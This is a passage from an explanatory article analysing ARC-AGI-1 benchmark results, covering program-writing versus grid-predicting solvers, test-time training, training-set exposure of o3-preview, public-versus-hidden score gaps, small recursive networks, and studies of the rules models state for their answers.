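| Program writer, 20,000 samples | 38.0% |
| Grid predictor without test-time training or reranking | 29.1% |
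| Grid predictor with both | 43.0% |
| Program writer and full grid predictor combined | 56.75% |

Reranking resembles the ARChitects' way of choosing among candidate grids.

Li and colleagues tested both methods on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-like puzzles grouped by concept. Programs did better at counting, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Counting takes one line of Python, but it is hard to define when an irregular shape looks horizontal. Programs also combine several simple rules more easily.

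The puzzles that were hard for the models differed from those that were hard for people. The models outscored the paid workers in LeGris and colleagues' study on the fifth of tasks that those workers found hardest, but scored lower than the workers on the easiest fifth. Some rules that are short in code are hard for a person to see, so solving a task that most people fail is not by itself a sign of deeper abstraction.

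### How test-time training narrowed the difference

In theory, the two methods should not differ this much. Li and colleagues point out that a large enough network with unlimited training data should learn to predict whatever grid the right program would produce. On this view, the difference comes from limited training.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of their paper on ARC, provides some evidence for this. It reports that Li's original grid predictor solved 42.2% of the tasks that the program writer solved, compared with 39.3% of all tasks. The grid predictor was therefore only slightly more likely to solve a task if the program writer had solved it. That is unusual, because two solvers normally both solve many of the easy tasks. With the more elaborate test-time training of Akyürek and colleagues,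 the same predictor solved 73.5% of the tasks that the program writer solved.

If the program writer's score was 38%, as in Li's table, these figures also show where the improvement occurred:

| Public evaluation tasks | Li's test-time training | Akyürek's test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the program writer | 42% | 74% |
| Not solved by the program writer | about 38% | about 40% |
| All | 39.3% | 53.0% |

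Almost all of the gain came from tasks that the program writer could already solve. Akyürek and colleagues infer that the training helps a network learn systematic patterns like those in programs. One of Cole and Osman's explanations is that the training only makes a network apply its rules more accurately. This would also fit the result, because accuracy should help most on tasks with an exact, computable rule.

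The grid predictor still failed on about a quarter of the tasks that the program writer solved. These tasks made up 10% of the whole set. Adding the program writer therefore still helped, and it helped Akyürek's own, weaker model even more, raising its score from 47.1% to 58.5%.

### Whether the top entries combined both methods

In their technical report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues state that the top entries combined induction and transduction. The entries themselves do not support this. Seven scored 40% or more on hidden tasks before o3:

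| Entry | Score | Hidden set | Writes programs | Predicts grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | Private | No | Yes |
| Berman | 53.6% | Semi-private | Yes | No |
| the ARChitects | 53.5% | Private | No | Yes |
| MIT and Cornell | 47.5% | Semi-private | Yes | Yes |
| Greenblatt | 43% | Semi-private | Yes | No |
| Barbadillo | 40% | Private | Yes | Yes |
| alijs | 40% | Private | Yes, by brute force | No |

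The three entries above 50% each used one method. They came from Barbadillo, from Franzen and colleagues (the ARChitects), and jointly from Akyürek's group at MIT and Li's at Cornell. The ARChitects describe no program writing at any point. Li and colleagues say the ARChitects benefited from synthetic puzzles that Li's group had generated with programs, but this affected only the training.

The joint entry had the highest public score on the 2024 leaderboards, 62.8%, but scored 15 points lower on the semi-private set. That drop is too large to be due to chance. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden tasks differ more from the training puzzles than the public ones do. Berman's system lost only 5 points, and Greenblatt's gained one. The ARChitects later beat the joint entry's public score, reaching 71.6% with transduction alone. Combining the methods clearly helped Li's and Akyürek's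 models, but it wasn't necessary for a top score.

### What brute-force search shows about the test

The best brute-force entry of 2020 solved only 20% of the private tasks, but together the entries solved 49%. ARC Prize concludes from the combined score that brute force can solve a large fraction of the test, and that this fraction carries little information about general intelligence.

The 49% is the share of tasks that at least one entry solved, and no single system achieved it. Calculating it requires the correct answers, but a real solver has only two attempts and no answer key. If 100 independent entries each had a 1% chance of producing the right grid by accident, at least one would succeed 63% of the time, but nobody could tell beforehand which one to trust. The ARChitects lost points this way even with a single model, which sometimes failed to pick the correct grid from its own candidates.

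A better figure for brute-force search is the 40% that alijs scored in 2024 with a single entry and the normal number of attempts. This score may be slightly inflated. ARC Prize warns that roughly 10,000 submissions over the years could have led solvers to overfit the same 100 tasks. Still, about two fifths of the private set did not require the machine to form an abstraction.

Much of the abstraction in those solutions came from people. Someone who writes an operation that finds objects or fills enclosed areas has already decided which concepts matter. Li and colleagues note that icecuber's author designed the program, which won in 2020, by looking at the public evaluation tasks. This probably explains much of its 22-point drop on the semi-private set.

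ARC Prize gave the other pooled figure when it announced o3's results. It wrote that "a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle solutions" could now score 81% on the private set, but did not explain how the ensemble chose its answers. The 81% is probably the share of tasks that at least one entry solved, because a system that reached it without the answer key would have been only four points short of the Grand Prize threshold and far above every actual entry. If so, the figure overstates what one system could do, for the same reason the 49% does.

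The two pools also have different implications for abstraction. The 2020 pool contained only brute-force searches, so brute force alone can explain a score of up to about 50%. o3-preview scored 75.7%, about 27 points higher than the 2020 pool. If brute force works about as well on the semi-private set as on the private one, then at least a quarter of the tasks o3-preview faced were tasks it solved that the 2020 searches would have missed. That assumption is uncertain, because ARC Prize itself has doubts about the relative difficulty of the two sets. The 2024 pool also included models that trained on each puzzle, and part of the dispute is whether those models form abstractions. The pool's 81% score therefore cannot show that only the remaining 19% of the test required abstraction.

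## How much practice on similar puzzles mattered

Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a system is less intelligent if it needs more practice to reach the same score, so judging a score requires knowing what the system trained on. Researchers know exactly how much practice some small networks had and roughly what the contest entries trained on, but they know very little about o3-preview's training.

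### What OpenAI disclosed about o3-preview

ARC Prize labelled o3-preview "tuned" in its December 2024 results because OpenAI said it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set. OpenAI had given no further details. ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without this training, so it could not estimate how much the training contributed to the model's performance.

o3-preview was trained on three quarters of the set, or 300 tasks. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck count 1,302 demonstration pairs in the whole set, so o3-preview was trained on roughly 1,000 of them.

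In April 2025 ARC Prize described the exposure differently, as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that means 750 of the 1,000 tasks. Only 400 of those could be training tasks, so OpenAI would have had to use at least 350 evaluation tasks. The wording is almost certainly loose, because a model trained on most of the public evaluation tasks would be very unlikely to fail 17% of them with six samples.

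OpenAI's staff played down the training on ARC tasks. *Worse performance was due to using a worse/less adapted agency scaffold*, a forum comment on the different versions of o3, relays OpenAI's position that the tasks were "just a tiny fraction of the o3 train set" and that the tested model was "fully general". The day after the announcement, Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on the 300 tasks, but an OpenAI employee denied that the company had fine-tuned the finished model on ARC. If the employee is right, the tasks were mixed in with much other training material, and there was no special ARC version of the model.

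Even so, a tiny fraction of a model's training can have a large effect on its score on one test. Driving lessons are a tiny fraction of most people's education, but few would pass a driving test without them. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o3-preview was only shown the 300 tasks with their solutions or attempted them repeatedly under reinforcement learning. Knowing this would help in judging how much the practice mattered.

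The o3 released in April 2025 supposedly had no reinforcement learning on ARC tasks. ARC Prize lists it as a different model from the earlier o3, so OpenAI could have trained it separately without those tasks. The same forum commenter finds the claim suspicious because a company cannot easily make a model unlearn something, but a separate training run would not have required any unlearning.

### Whether the training was fair

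Some readers thought OpenAI's preparation had spoiled the test. One forum discussion is titled *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*. A contributor replied that OpenAI followed the rules and did not even use the whole training set. The contributor thought the examples mostly teach a model how to format its answers, and perhaps how to approach such puzzles at all. Nobody had complained about the previous champion, which trained only on ARC puzzles while solving them.

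The test's design supports this reply. As Chollet and colleagues explain, solvers are meant to learn from the training tasks, and one that memorized all 400 would still not have the rule for any hidden task.

Mitchell holds ARC solvers to a stricter standard. The test attracted her because of the assumption that a solver "should not need extensive (or really any) training on the domain itself". She points out that the winners of the 2024 contest also fail this standard, because they trained on ARC-like puzzles far more heavily than OpenAI seems to have done. In a footnote, she asks whether o3 could have done as well without its ARC training.

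OpenAI did not cheat, since it used the published training tasks for their stated purpose. Its use of them is a bigger concern when comparing models. o3-preview's 75.7% usually appears next to GPT-4o's 5% and o1's 35%, and neither of those models is known to have been trained on the tasks in the same way. Part of the rise from o1 to o3-preview may therefore come from familiarity with the format. The contest systems are a fairer comparison in this respect because they were also trained for the test.

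### What the contest systems practised on

Most of the contest teams that trained networks needed far more puzzles than ARC provides, and they had two main ways to get them.

RE-ARC, which Michael Hodel released in 2024, creates new examples of existing puzzles. Hodel wrote a generator program for each of the 400 public training tasks. For a puzzle like 0ca9ddb6, such a program would scatter red, blue and other cells over an empty grid and then draw the correct markings. The programs can produce any number of new grids, but only for the same 400 rules.

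Wen-Ding Li's team generated about 400,000 synthetic puzzles with rules of their own. These can be confused with the RE-ARC data used in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025), which consists of about 400,000 extra pairs, 1,000 for each of the 400 training tasks. The RE-ARC data therefore gives a network a thousand examples of each of 400 rules, while Li's collection gives it a few examples of each of hundreds of thousands of rules, although many of those rules must resemble one another.

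MindsAI's practice material is the least documented. Chollet and colleagues report that the team trained its model on the public evaluation set and on synthetic data, but not how it generated the synthetic data or how much it used. Because the model had trained on the public evaluation tasks, its score on them would not show how well it solves new tasks, so only its private score of 55.5% is useful for judging that.

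Generated puzzles remained important after 2024. NVARC, the winning entry in the 2025 contest, used puzzles made by mixing concepts from different puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues give the number as 103,000 valid puzzles in one passage and 266,000 in another. That contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but the approach was still to generate so many rules that some would be close to the hidden ones.

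### Conceptual leakage

This approach worried the ARChitects (Franzen and colleagues) because a generated puzzle might happen to use the same kind of rule as an evaluation task, making that task much easier for a network that has practised on the puzzle. They call this problem "conceptual leakage".

Suppose 0ca9ddb6 were a hidden task, and a collection of 400,000 synthetic puzzles included one where green cells gain grey corners and pink cells gain grey sides. A search for duplicates would find nothing, because no grid in the collection would match the hidden task. But a network trained on the collection would already have learned the one idea the task requires, that a cell's colour can determine the shape drawn around it, and would only have to identify the new colours.

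Whether this is a fault is partly a matter of degree, because the official training set is also meant to teach concepts that recur in the hidden tasks. But Chollet chose those 400 tasks for that purpose, while nobody has checked how much of the hidden sets a large synthetic collection covers. People who knew the public evaluation tasks also made some of the collections, and may have had those tasks in mind.

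Franzen and colleagues therefore trained only on RE-ARC and the demonstration pairs of each test puzzle. Their system solved 73.3% of the ConceptARC puzzles with the same settings that had given 71.6% on the public evaluation set. This is good evidence that they had not merely fitted the system to the official public tasks, although both collections are public and therefore less well protected than the hidden sets.

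It is less clear whether the winning contest entry followed the same rule. Li's team wrote that its synthetic puzzles had helped the ARChitects, but the ARChitects' 2025 paper lists RE-ARC as the only additional dataset. Both statements can be true if the contest entry and the paper's system were trained differently. In that case, the version trained on RE-ARC alone has no score on the hidden tasks. The paper does show that a solver can reach 71.6% on the public tasks without practising on any new rules.

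### The gap between public and hidden scores

If a solver's score depends on familiarity with the public tasks, it should do worse on hidden ones. The ARChitects' contest entry solved 72.5 out of 100 public tasks, according to Chollet and colleagues, and scored 53.5% on the private set, a drop of 19 points. The ARChitects' 71.6% on the public evaluation set comes from a different version of the system.

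The table lists the systems that solved at least 39% of the public evaluation tasks and also have a hidden score. Weaker systems' scores have less room to fall, so the gaps between their public and hidden scores are hard to compare with these. The ARChitects' hidden score comes from the private set and all the others from the semi-private set.

| System | Public score | Hidden score | Drop in points | How its developers fitted it to ARC |
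|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber | 39% | 17% | 22 | Hand-written grid operations |
| the ARChitects | 72.5% | 53.5% | 19 | Training on ARC-like puzzles |
| Akyürek and Li's joint entry | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15 | Training on ARC-like puzzles |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7 | 300 training tasks among much else |
| Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 5 | Prompts for a general model |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4 | 300 training tasks among much else |
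| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 | Prompts for a general model |

The three systems built specifically for ARC lost between 15 and 22 points, while those based on general language models lost at most 7. Each loss has a standard error of about 5 points, so the ranking within each group means little, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

The most innocent explanation of such gaps is that the sets differ in difficulty, which ARC Prize already suspected in 2024. Chollet had created the public evaluation set first, and he and his colleagues later cited anecdotal evidence that the sets are not equally hard for people. But if the semi-private tasks were simply harder, Greenblatt's and Berman's systems should have lost about as much as the joint entry did, since they started from similar scores and faced the same tasks. Difficulty can explain only a few points of the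 larger drops, unless the hidden tasks are harder in a way that particularly affects specialised solvers.

Leaked solutions don't explain the pattern either. GPT-4o and Claude were probably trained on the public solutions on GitHub. If leakage caused the gaps, the systems built on these models should have had the largest ones, but Greenblatt's had none.

Developers who train a network for ARC try many versions, test each on the public evaluation set and keep whatever works best there. Even if the network never trains on an evaluation task, the developers' choices gradually come to suit those 400 tasks. Writing grid operations or puzzle generators with the public tasks in view has the same effect. Berman and Greenblatt also tuned their systems, but they had less to tune because they used someone else's model.

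o3-preview's small gap makes it unlikely that OpenAI had fitted the model to the public evaluation tasks, but it cannot reveal how much the model gained from the training tasks, which would help about equally with public and hidden puzzles.

### Ten thousand scores from one private set

The private set also has a weakness, because all four ARC competitions up to 2024 used the same 100 tasks and showed contestants their scores while the contests were still running. Each of the roughly 10,000 scores revealed a little about the hidden tasks.

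A team can fit its solver to these 100 tasks without meaning to. Suppose it submits twelve versions, about the average number of entries per team in 2024. The versions are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two tasks. The best of the twelve will score about three tasks above their average. If the team builds its next version on that one, it may keep some features that happened to suit these tasks but would not help on others. Teams at the top of the leaderboard had good reason to submit more often than average.

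This would inflate the private scores, so it cannot explain why they are lower than the public ones. It suggests that the ARChitects' true drop is somewhat larger than 19 points, and that the contest's leaders would have scored a few points lower on a fresh private set. o3-preview's score does not have this problem, since nobody could submit hundreds of versions of it and see how each one scored.

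### ARC's colour code in newer models

Commercial models released after o3 may have had much more practice, and their own reasoning provides some evidence of this. A language model given a grid as text sees only digits, such as 2 for red and 3 for green. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a short summary of ARC Prize's December 2025 analysis, reports that models used the correct colours in their reasoning without being told about them.

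Nothing in the digits connects 3 with green, so a model that makes the connection must have been trained on some ARC material, though how much is unclear. The colour code appears in ARC's public files and in many papers and discussions, so a model could learn it from text about the test without training on any puzzles. This finding alone does not justify the summary's description of it as evidence of overfitting, because a model can have learned the code and still be unable to solve an unfamiliar task.

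The finding undermines any claim that the newest models had no practice on similar puzzles before being tested on ARC-AGI-1. Their scores above 90% may reflect a good deal of such practice, whether or not their developers intended it. Outsiders cannot measure the effect because they cannot retrain the same models without the ARC material.

### Networks that trained only on grid puzzles

Several groups have built small networks without training them on any text. Such a network starts with only what its designers built into it, and its developers can list every puzzle it has been trained on.

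CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu presented in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), removes the most practice. It has no training set and works on one puzzle at a time. It relies on minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation is the one that takes the least information to write down. For puzzle 0ca9ddb6, listing the colour of every output cell takes much more information than stating the rule about corners and sides once and applying it to each input. Searching for the shortest description of the examples therefore pushes the system towards the rule.

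The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) trains only on ARC puzzles. It has 27 million weights and passes its intermediate results repeatedly through two modules that work at different speeds. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with one smaller network. VARC, from Hu and colleagues, does not pass intermediate results through the same modules repeatedly.

The table gives their scores on the public evaluation set, as Hu and colleagues report them. Hu and colleagues do not list a score for CompressARC, but write that VARC without earlier training did better than CompressARC under similar conditions.

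| Network | Weights | Practice before the final answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | not listed | The puzzle itself | below 26.4% |
| VARC without earlier training | 18 million | The puzzle itself | 26.4% |
| HRM | 27 million | Training tasks and the demonstrations of all test puzzles | 40.3% |
| TRM | 7 million | Training tasks and the demonstrations of all test puzzles | 44.6% |
| VARC | 18 million | Training tasks, RE-ARC, then the puzzle itself | 54.5% |
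| Several VARC networks voting | 73 million | The same | 60.4% |

Hu and colleagues say the last result closes the gap to the average human score of 60.2%. The comparison is reasonable because both figures are for the public evaluation set, but systems built for ARC have tended to score at least 15 points lower on hidden tasks. Hu and colleagues also compare VARC with commercial language models. That comparison favors VARC even more, because the language models' scores come from ARC Prize's leaderboard and so from the semi-private set.

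Still, 54.5% is a remarkable score for a network with 18 million weights and no knowledge of language. It is higher than the 53% that the released version of o3 scored at medium effort on the semi-private tasks, though the network would probably lose that lead on hidden puzzles. Much of what ARC-AGI-1 measures evidently does not depend on training on internet text.

### How HRM and TRM learn a puzzle

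Most contest systems train on the training tasks and receive each test puzzle only afterwards. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck explain that the recursive networks, HRM and TRM, instead train on the test puzzles' demonstration pairs together with the rest of their training data. That data excludes the test answers but includes examples from every puzzle on which the networks are tested.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined how a trained TRM uses this preparation. Each puzzle has an identifier, and the network learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each identifier. They ran the network on all 400 public evaluation tasks with the correct identifiers, with the same blank identifier for every puzzle, and with random identifiers. It solved 40% of the tasks with the correct identifiers and none with blank or random ones.

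They suggest that the identifier works as a key. During training, the network stores something like a program for each puzzle, and the key retrieves it. The network did not memorize the test answers, which it never saw. But it cannot infer a new puzzle's rule from three examples unless someone first gives the puzzle an identifier and trains the network on it. In TRM's case, then, the learning that ARC is supposed to measure happens during one long training run rather than at test time.

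Repeated passes through TRM's recursive module added little to its score. Roye-Azar and colleagues read out the answer after each pass and found that the score rose from 38.25% after the first to 40.5% after the fourth. Voting added more, since the 40% comes from taking the most common answer across 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle, and a single run on the original version scored 29.25%. These figures are lower than the 44.6% in the table partly because they are based on one attempt per puzzle. The released network also used fewer passes than the strongest version of TRM.

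Researchers raised similar doubts about HRM. ARC Prize published an analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, in August 2025. Roye-Azar and colleagues write that researchers in follow-up work attributed much of HRM's performance to transformed copies of the puzzles and to "deep supervision", a training method that corrects the network's answer at many intermediate steps. Both concern the network's training more than its two-speed design.

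Including the test puzzles in TRM's main training seems to have helped it. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck left them out and then trained the model on each one separately, its best score was 37.5%, seven points below the published result. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that VARC scored about 10 points lower when trained on all the test puzzles together than when trained on each alone, perhaps because the network lost what it had learned from the training puzzles.

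### What the extra practice added to VARC

VARC also provides the best measurement of how much practice helps, because two groups trained the same network with different amounts of it. Hu and colleagues used the training tasks and RE-ARC, while Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck left out RE-ARC. The versions below were all trained the same amount on the test puzzle itself, typically on 51 variants shown about 15,300 times in total. The two versions with earlier training had also processed the same number of examples during it, about 40 million.

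| What VARC practised on before it met the test puzzle | Public evaluation score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.1% |
| The 400 training tasks | 34.9% |
| The 400 training tasks and RE-ARC | 54.5% |

The training tasks added 9 points and RE-ARC another 20. This comparison uses results from two laboratories, and the first two rows come from single runs. But when the laboratories ran nearly the same experiment, without earlier training, Hu and colleagues measured 26.4% and Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck 26.1%. Hu and colleagues also ran their full version four times, and its score varied by less than a point.

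RE-ARC contains no new rules, so VARC did not gain its 20 points by practising the rules of the evaluation tasks. More repetition does not explain the gain either. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck increased the earlier training from 40 million examples to 130 million without RE-ARC, the score stayed at about 34%. Using 1,001 transformed copies of each training task instead of 51 lowered it to 28.8%. Rotating a grid or changing its colours makes a puzzle look different but keeps its objects in the same arrangement, whereas RE-ARC produces new arrangements.

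A likely reason is that new arrangements help the network learn which features of a puzzle matter. From the original examples of 0ca9ddb6, a network might associate the yellow corners with red cells, with cells near the right edge, or with the particular spacing of the coloured cells. A thousand random grids rule out everything except the colour. A network that has learned to ignore such coincidences in 400 puzzles may be less likely to rely on them in a new one.

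Hodel deserves some of the credit for VARC's results. To write each of RE-ARC's 400 generators, he had to understand a training task's rule and decide what could vary without changing it. The generators therefore contain a human solution to every training task, and VARC learned from their output. In Chollet's terms, RE-ARC adds to the network's experience, but that experience is unusually informative because Hodel had already abstracted the rules.

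More training on the test puzzle can partly replace practice on others. With about 20 times as much training on each puzzle, VARC scored 34.4% without any earlier training, almost exactly as much as it had gained from the 400 training tasks. Combining the two raised its score to 39.4%. No version without RE-ARC scored above 40%.

The designers' own knowledge raised the score about as much as practice did. Hu and colleagues started with a plain version of the network that read the grid as a single line of cells. They then built in the two-dimensional layout, let the network look at small patches instead of single cells, and trained it on grids that they had moved and enlarged at random. Together these changes raised the score by 27.7 points, from about 27% to 54.5%. Without any earlier practice, the improved network's score also falls to about 27%.

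### How far this explains o3-preview's score

The small networks show that a few hundred training tasks can make a large difference, but they are not pretrained. Pretraining has already exposed a large language model to counting, symmetry and neighbouring cells in many other forms, so it should have less to learn from the same tasks.

The ARChitects' model is a closer comparison to o3-preview because it began as an ordinary language model. After practising on generated versions of all 400 training tasks, but before any training on the test puzzles, it solved 18.3% of the public evaluation tasks, slightly fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved without such practice. o3-preview scored 82.8% on the same tasks after training on 300 of the 400 training tasks. The comparison is rough because the models differ enormously in size, but it makes it very unlikely that practice on the training set alone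 could produce o3-preview's result.

Practice may still have made o3-preview's reasoning more productive. Earlier training more than doubled the score VARC reached after training on each test puzzle, and the ARChitects' model rose from 18.3% to 44.5% once it could train on the puzzles. Both systems needed preparation and adaptation together. If long reasoning works in a similar way, training on the 300 tasks could have added many points to o3-preview's score, even though it would have added few for a model that answered at once. Comparing o3-preview with the released o3 can't show how many, because the two differ in more than their ARC training.

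## Error analysis and stated rules: how the models solved the puzzles

A model's mistakes and the rules it gives for its answers are more direct evidence of how it solves new puzzles than what it was trained on. Several groups have studied these mistakes and rules, though mostly in models released after o3-preview.

### A correct grid from the wrong rule

In one puzzle from ConceptARC, the set of ARC-like puzzles grouped by concept, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is the colour of the middle cell. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as digits, stated a different rule. It took the colours that occur least often, sorted their digits and returned the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. Its output was correct. The rows below are invented, but they show how this can happen:

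| | Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 2 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Demonstration 2 | 3 3 7 3 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Test input | 1 4 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Another possible input | 6 1 4 | 1 | 4 |

Both rules fit the demonstrations and give the right test output. They differ only on the last row, which the solver never has to answer. Since ARC-AGI-1 tasks typically have a single test input, a solver that uses a shortcut gets full credit whenever that input doesn't expose the shortcut.

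### The tasks that o3-preview failed

With 1,024 samples per task, o3-preview still failed 34 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or about 9%. ARC Prize considered these tasks straightforward for people. It published the model's attempts and asked readers to work out what the failures had in common.

Mikel Bober-Irizar, a researcher who writes online as anokas, proposed an answer within days in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. He sorted the tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. Earlier language models solved many of the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3-preview could handle tasks with up to perhaps 4,096.

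In the data that LeGris and colleagues collected from paid workers, the size of a task made little difference to how many people solved it. o3-preview did better than the average worker on small tasks and worse on the largest. This suggests that the model's difficulty with large tasks wasn't simply due to harder rules, since people should have struggled with those too.

Most tasks have around 1,000 cells in their demonstrations, so a model that learns to handle slightly larger grids can suddenly solve much of the test. Bober-Irizar therefore suspects that ARC understated how well earlier models could reason and overstated how much o3 improved.

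He also tested the effect of size directly on o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, by duplicating every row and column of a puzzle. This quadruples the number of cells but leaves the rule much the same. Of 39 tasks that o1-mini had solved at the first try, it solved only 8 when they were enlarged. Some of that drop is chance, because the model does not solve the same tasks every time. The 39 came from a rerun of 57 tasks that ARC Prize had recorded as solved, a repeat rate of 68%. At that rate, o1-mini would have solved about 27 of the 39 again at their original size, so most of the drop to 8 must come from the enlargement.

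### Where a large grid causes trouble

Language models read grids row by row, so two vertically adjacent cells in a grid 30 cells wide are about 60 tokens apart. To recognise a tall object, a model must connect digits scattered through the text. In earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA, Bober-Irizar found that letting a model also read the grid column by column could as much as double its score.

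Larger grids also make the answer harder to write out. A model that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time will produce a perfect 9-cell grid in 99% of attempts, but a perfect 900-cell grid in only 41%. In several of o3-preview's failures, Bober-Irizar saw that the answer followed the right idea but skipped a row or had the wrong grid size.

However, random slips probably don't explain most of the 34 failures, because a majority vote over 1,024 samples, if OpenAI used one, would usually correct them. The model more likely repeated the same mistake in many samples, such as misreading an object or settling on a wrong rule.

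The title of Bober-Irizar's post therefore claims more than his evidence shows. Puzzle size clearly causes failures, and ARC was not meant to measure how well a model handles long strings of digits. But his enlargement test cannot distinguish a model that misreads a puzzle from one that reads it correctly and then fails to find the rule or write out the answer. He acknowledges that o1-mini may have failed either in reading the puzzle or in writing out the answer.

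### How Beger and colleagues graded the models' rules

Asking a model for its rule is one way to separate these possibilities. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this with the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people. It has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and each task has three test inputs, which makes 480 questions.

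The models received each puzzle either as digits or as an image, with or without permission to run Python code. They had one attempt, and their answer had to contain the output grid and a rule in plain English. For comparison, the team used unpublished data from an earlier study in which people recruited online solved the puzzles as pictures and described their rules.

The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the concept behind the puzzle. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else, as Claude's did in the puzzle about the middle colour. An incorrect rule does not fit the demonstrations. One person graded each rule and a second reviewed it. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed 85% of the time.

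The table shows the rules behind correct grids. The models worked from text at medium reasoning effort, with Python available.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
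| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 slightly outscored the people, but 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Beger and colleagues set this against 7% for people. That makes people look a little too good, because it counts every unclassifiable human rule as if it were acceptable. Leaving those rules out raises the human figure to 9%. If all of them had been bad, it would be 26%, and the difference from o3 would disappear. This is unlikely, since most were probably just badly written, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain.

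Some shortcuts used the digits that stand for colours, for example by treating the colour with the largest digit as special. Others replaced an idea with a measurement. To find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This worked on the demonstrations because a partly covered shape has fewer visible cells, but it would fail if the bottom shape were dense.

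The line between intended and unintended rules is not always clear. To decide which cells lay outside a shape, Gemini checked whether they touched an empty region connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers graded this as unintended because it uses connections between neighbouring cells instead of the concept of containment, but a mathematician might well define "outside" the same way.

Shortcuts also lowered the models' scores. The published percentages imply that o3 stated an intended rule for about 275 of the 480 questions and produced the correct grid for 264 of them, or 96%. It stated an unintended rule for about 137 and produced the correct grid for 76 of those, or 55%. A correct grid is therefore evidence that a model used the intended rule, though far from proof. Requiring correct answers to all three test inputs would strengthen that evidence.

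### Whether the models used the rules they stated

A model might find its answer one way and describe another. To check this, Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid the model had produced. With text input, the rule matched the grid in 98% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's.

When the grid is correct, a matching rule is weak evidence of which rule the model used, because the intended rule would have produced the same grid. But more than half of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule, and since nearly all of its rules matched its grids, these shortcuts must usually produce the same mistakes o3 made. An explanation made up afterwards would not normally reproduce those mistakes, unless the model had fitted it to its own wrong answer. The stated rules are therefore reasonable evidence of what the models did, at least for wrong answers.

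When the researchers ran 48 of the questions three times, each model's overall accuracy barely changed, but its stated rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the questions. A shortcut in one run therefore does not mean that the model cannot find the intended rule.

Beger and colleagues concede that people might also use more shortcuts if they had to read the puzzles as digits, which nobody in the study did. They claim only that high accuracy on digits does not establish humanlike abstraction. A commenter on Mitchell's newsletter, aiguide, wondered whether the models would state more humanlike rules if prompted to approach the task as a person would. The experiments did not include such a prompt.

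The team also ran a small test on ARC-AGI-1 itself, giving GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "!" and "&". Its score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The choice of labels should not matter, so the researchers suspect that training on ARC has made the model depend on the usual digits. Models may also handle grids of digits better than grids of punctuation even without training on ARC. GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the tasks without digits, so shortcuts based on the order of the numbers cannot explain most of its score.

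### Perception in the image experiments

With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, the reverse of the pattern with text. At medium effort, o3's accuracy on ConceptARC fell from 77% with text to under 6% with images. Access to Python raised the image score to 29%, largely because o3 could run image-processing code. With Python, o3 stated an intended rule for 40% of the questions, so it often found the rule but failed to produce the grid. Gemini had the largest gap, with intended rules for 23.5% of the questions and correct grids for 5.8%. Many of the errors were visual, such as misjudging the dimensions of a grid.

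In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the puzzles' difficulty lies in perception. A model first describes the images in words, one at a time, so that it cannot compare inputs with outputs and start working out the rule. A model then receives the descriptions along with the images and tries to solve the puzzle. The researchers reasoned that if the descriptions helped, the model must have had trouble seeing the images.

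The descriptions raised GPT-4o's score on Mini-ARC, a version of ARC with smaller grids, from 8% to 20%. They also raised its score from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, where the solver must find what one set of drawings has in common that another set lacks. The largest of these gains was on ACRE, a test about which objects switch on a light. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, scored 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o by itself scored 93%.

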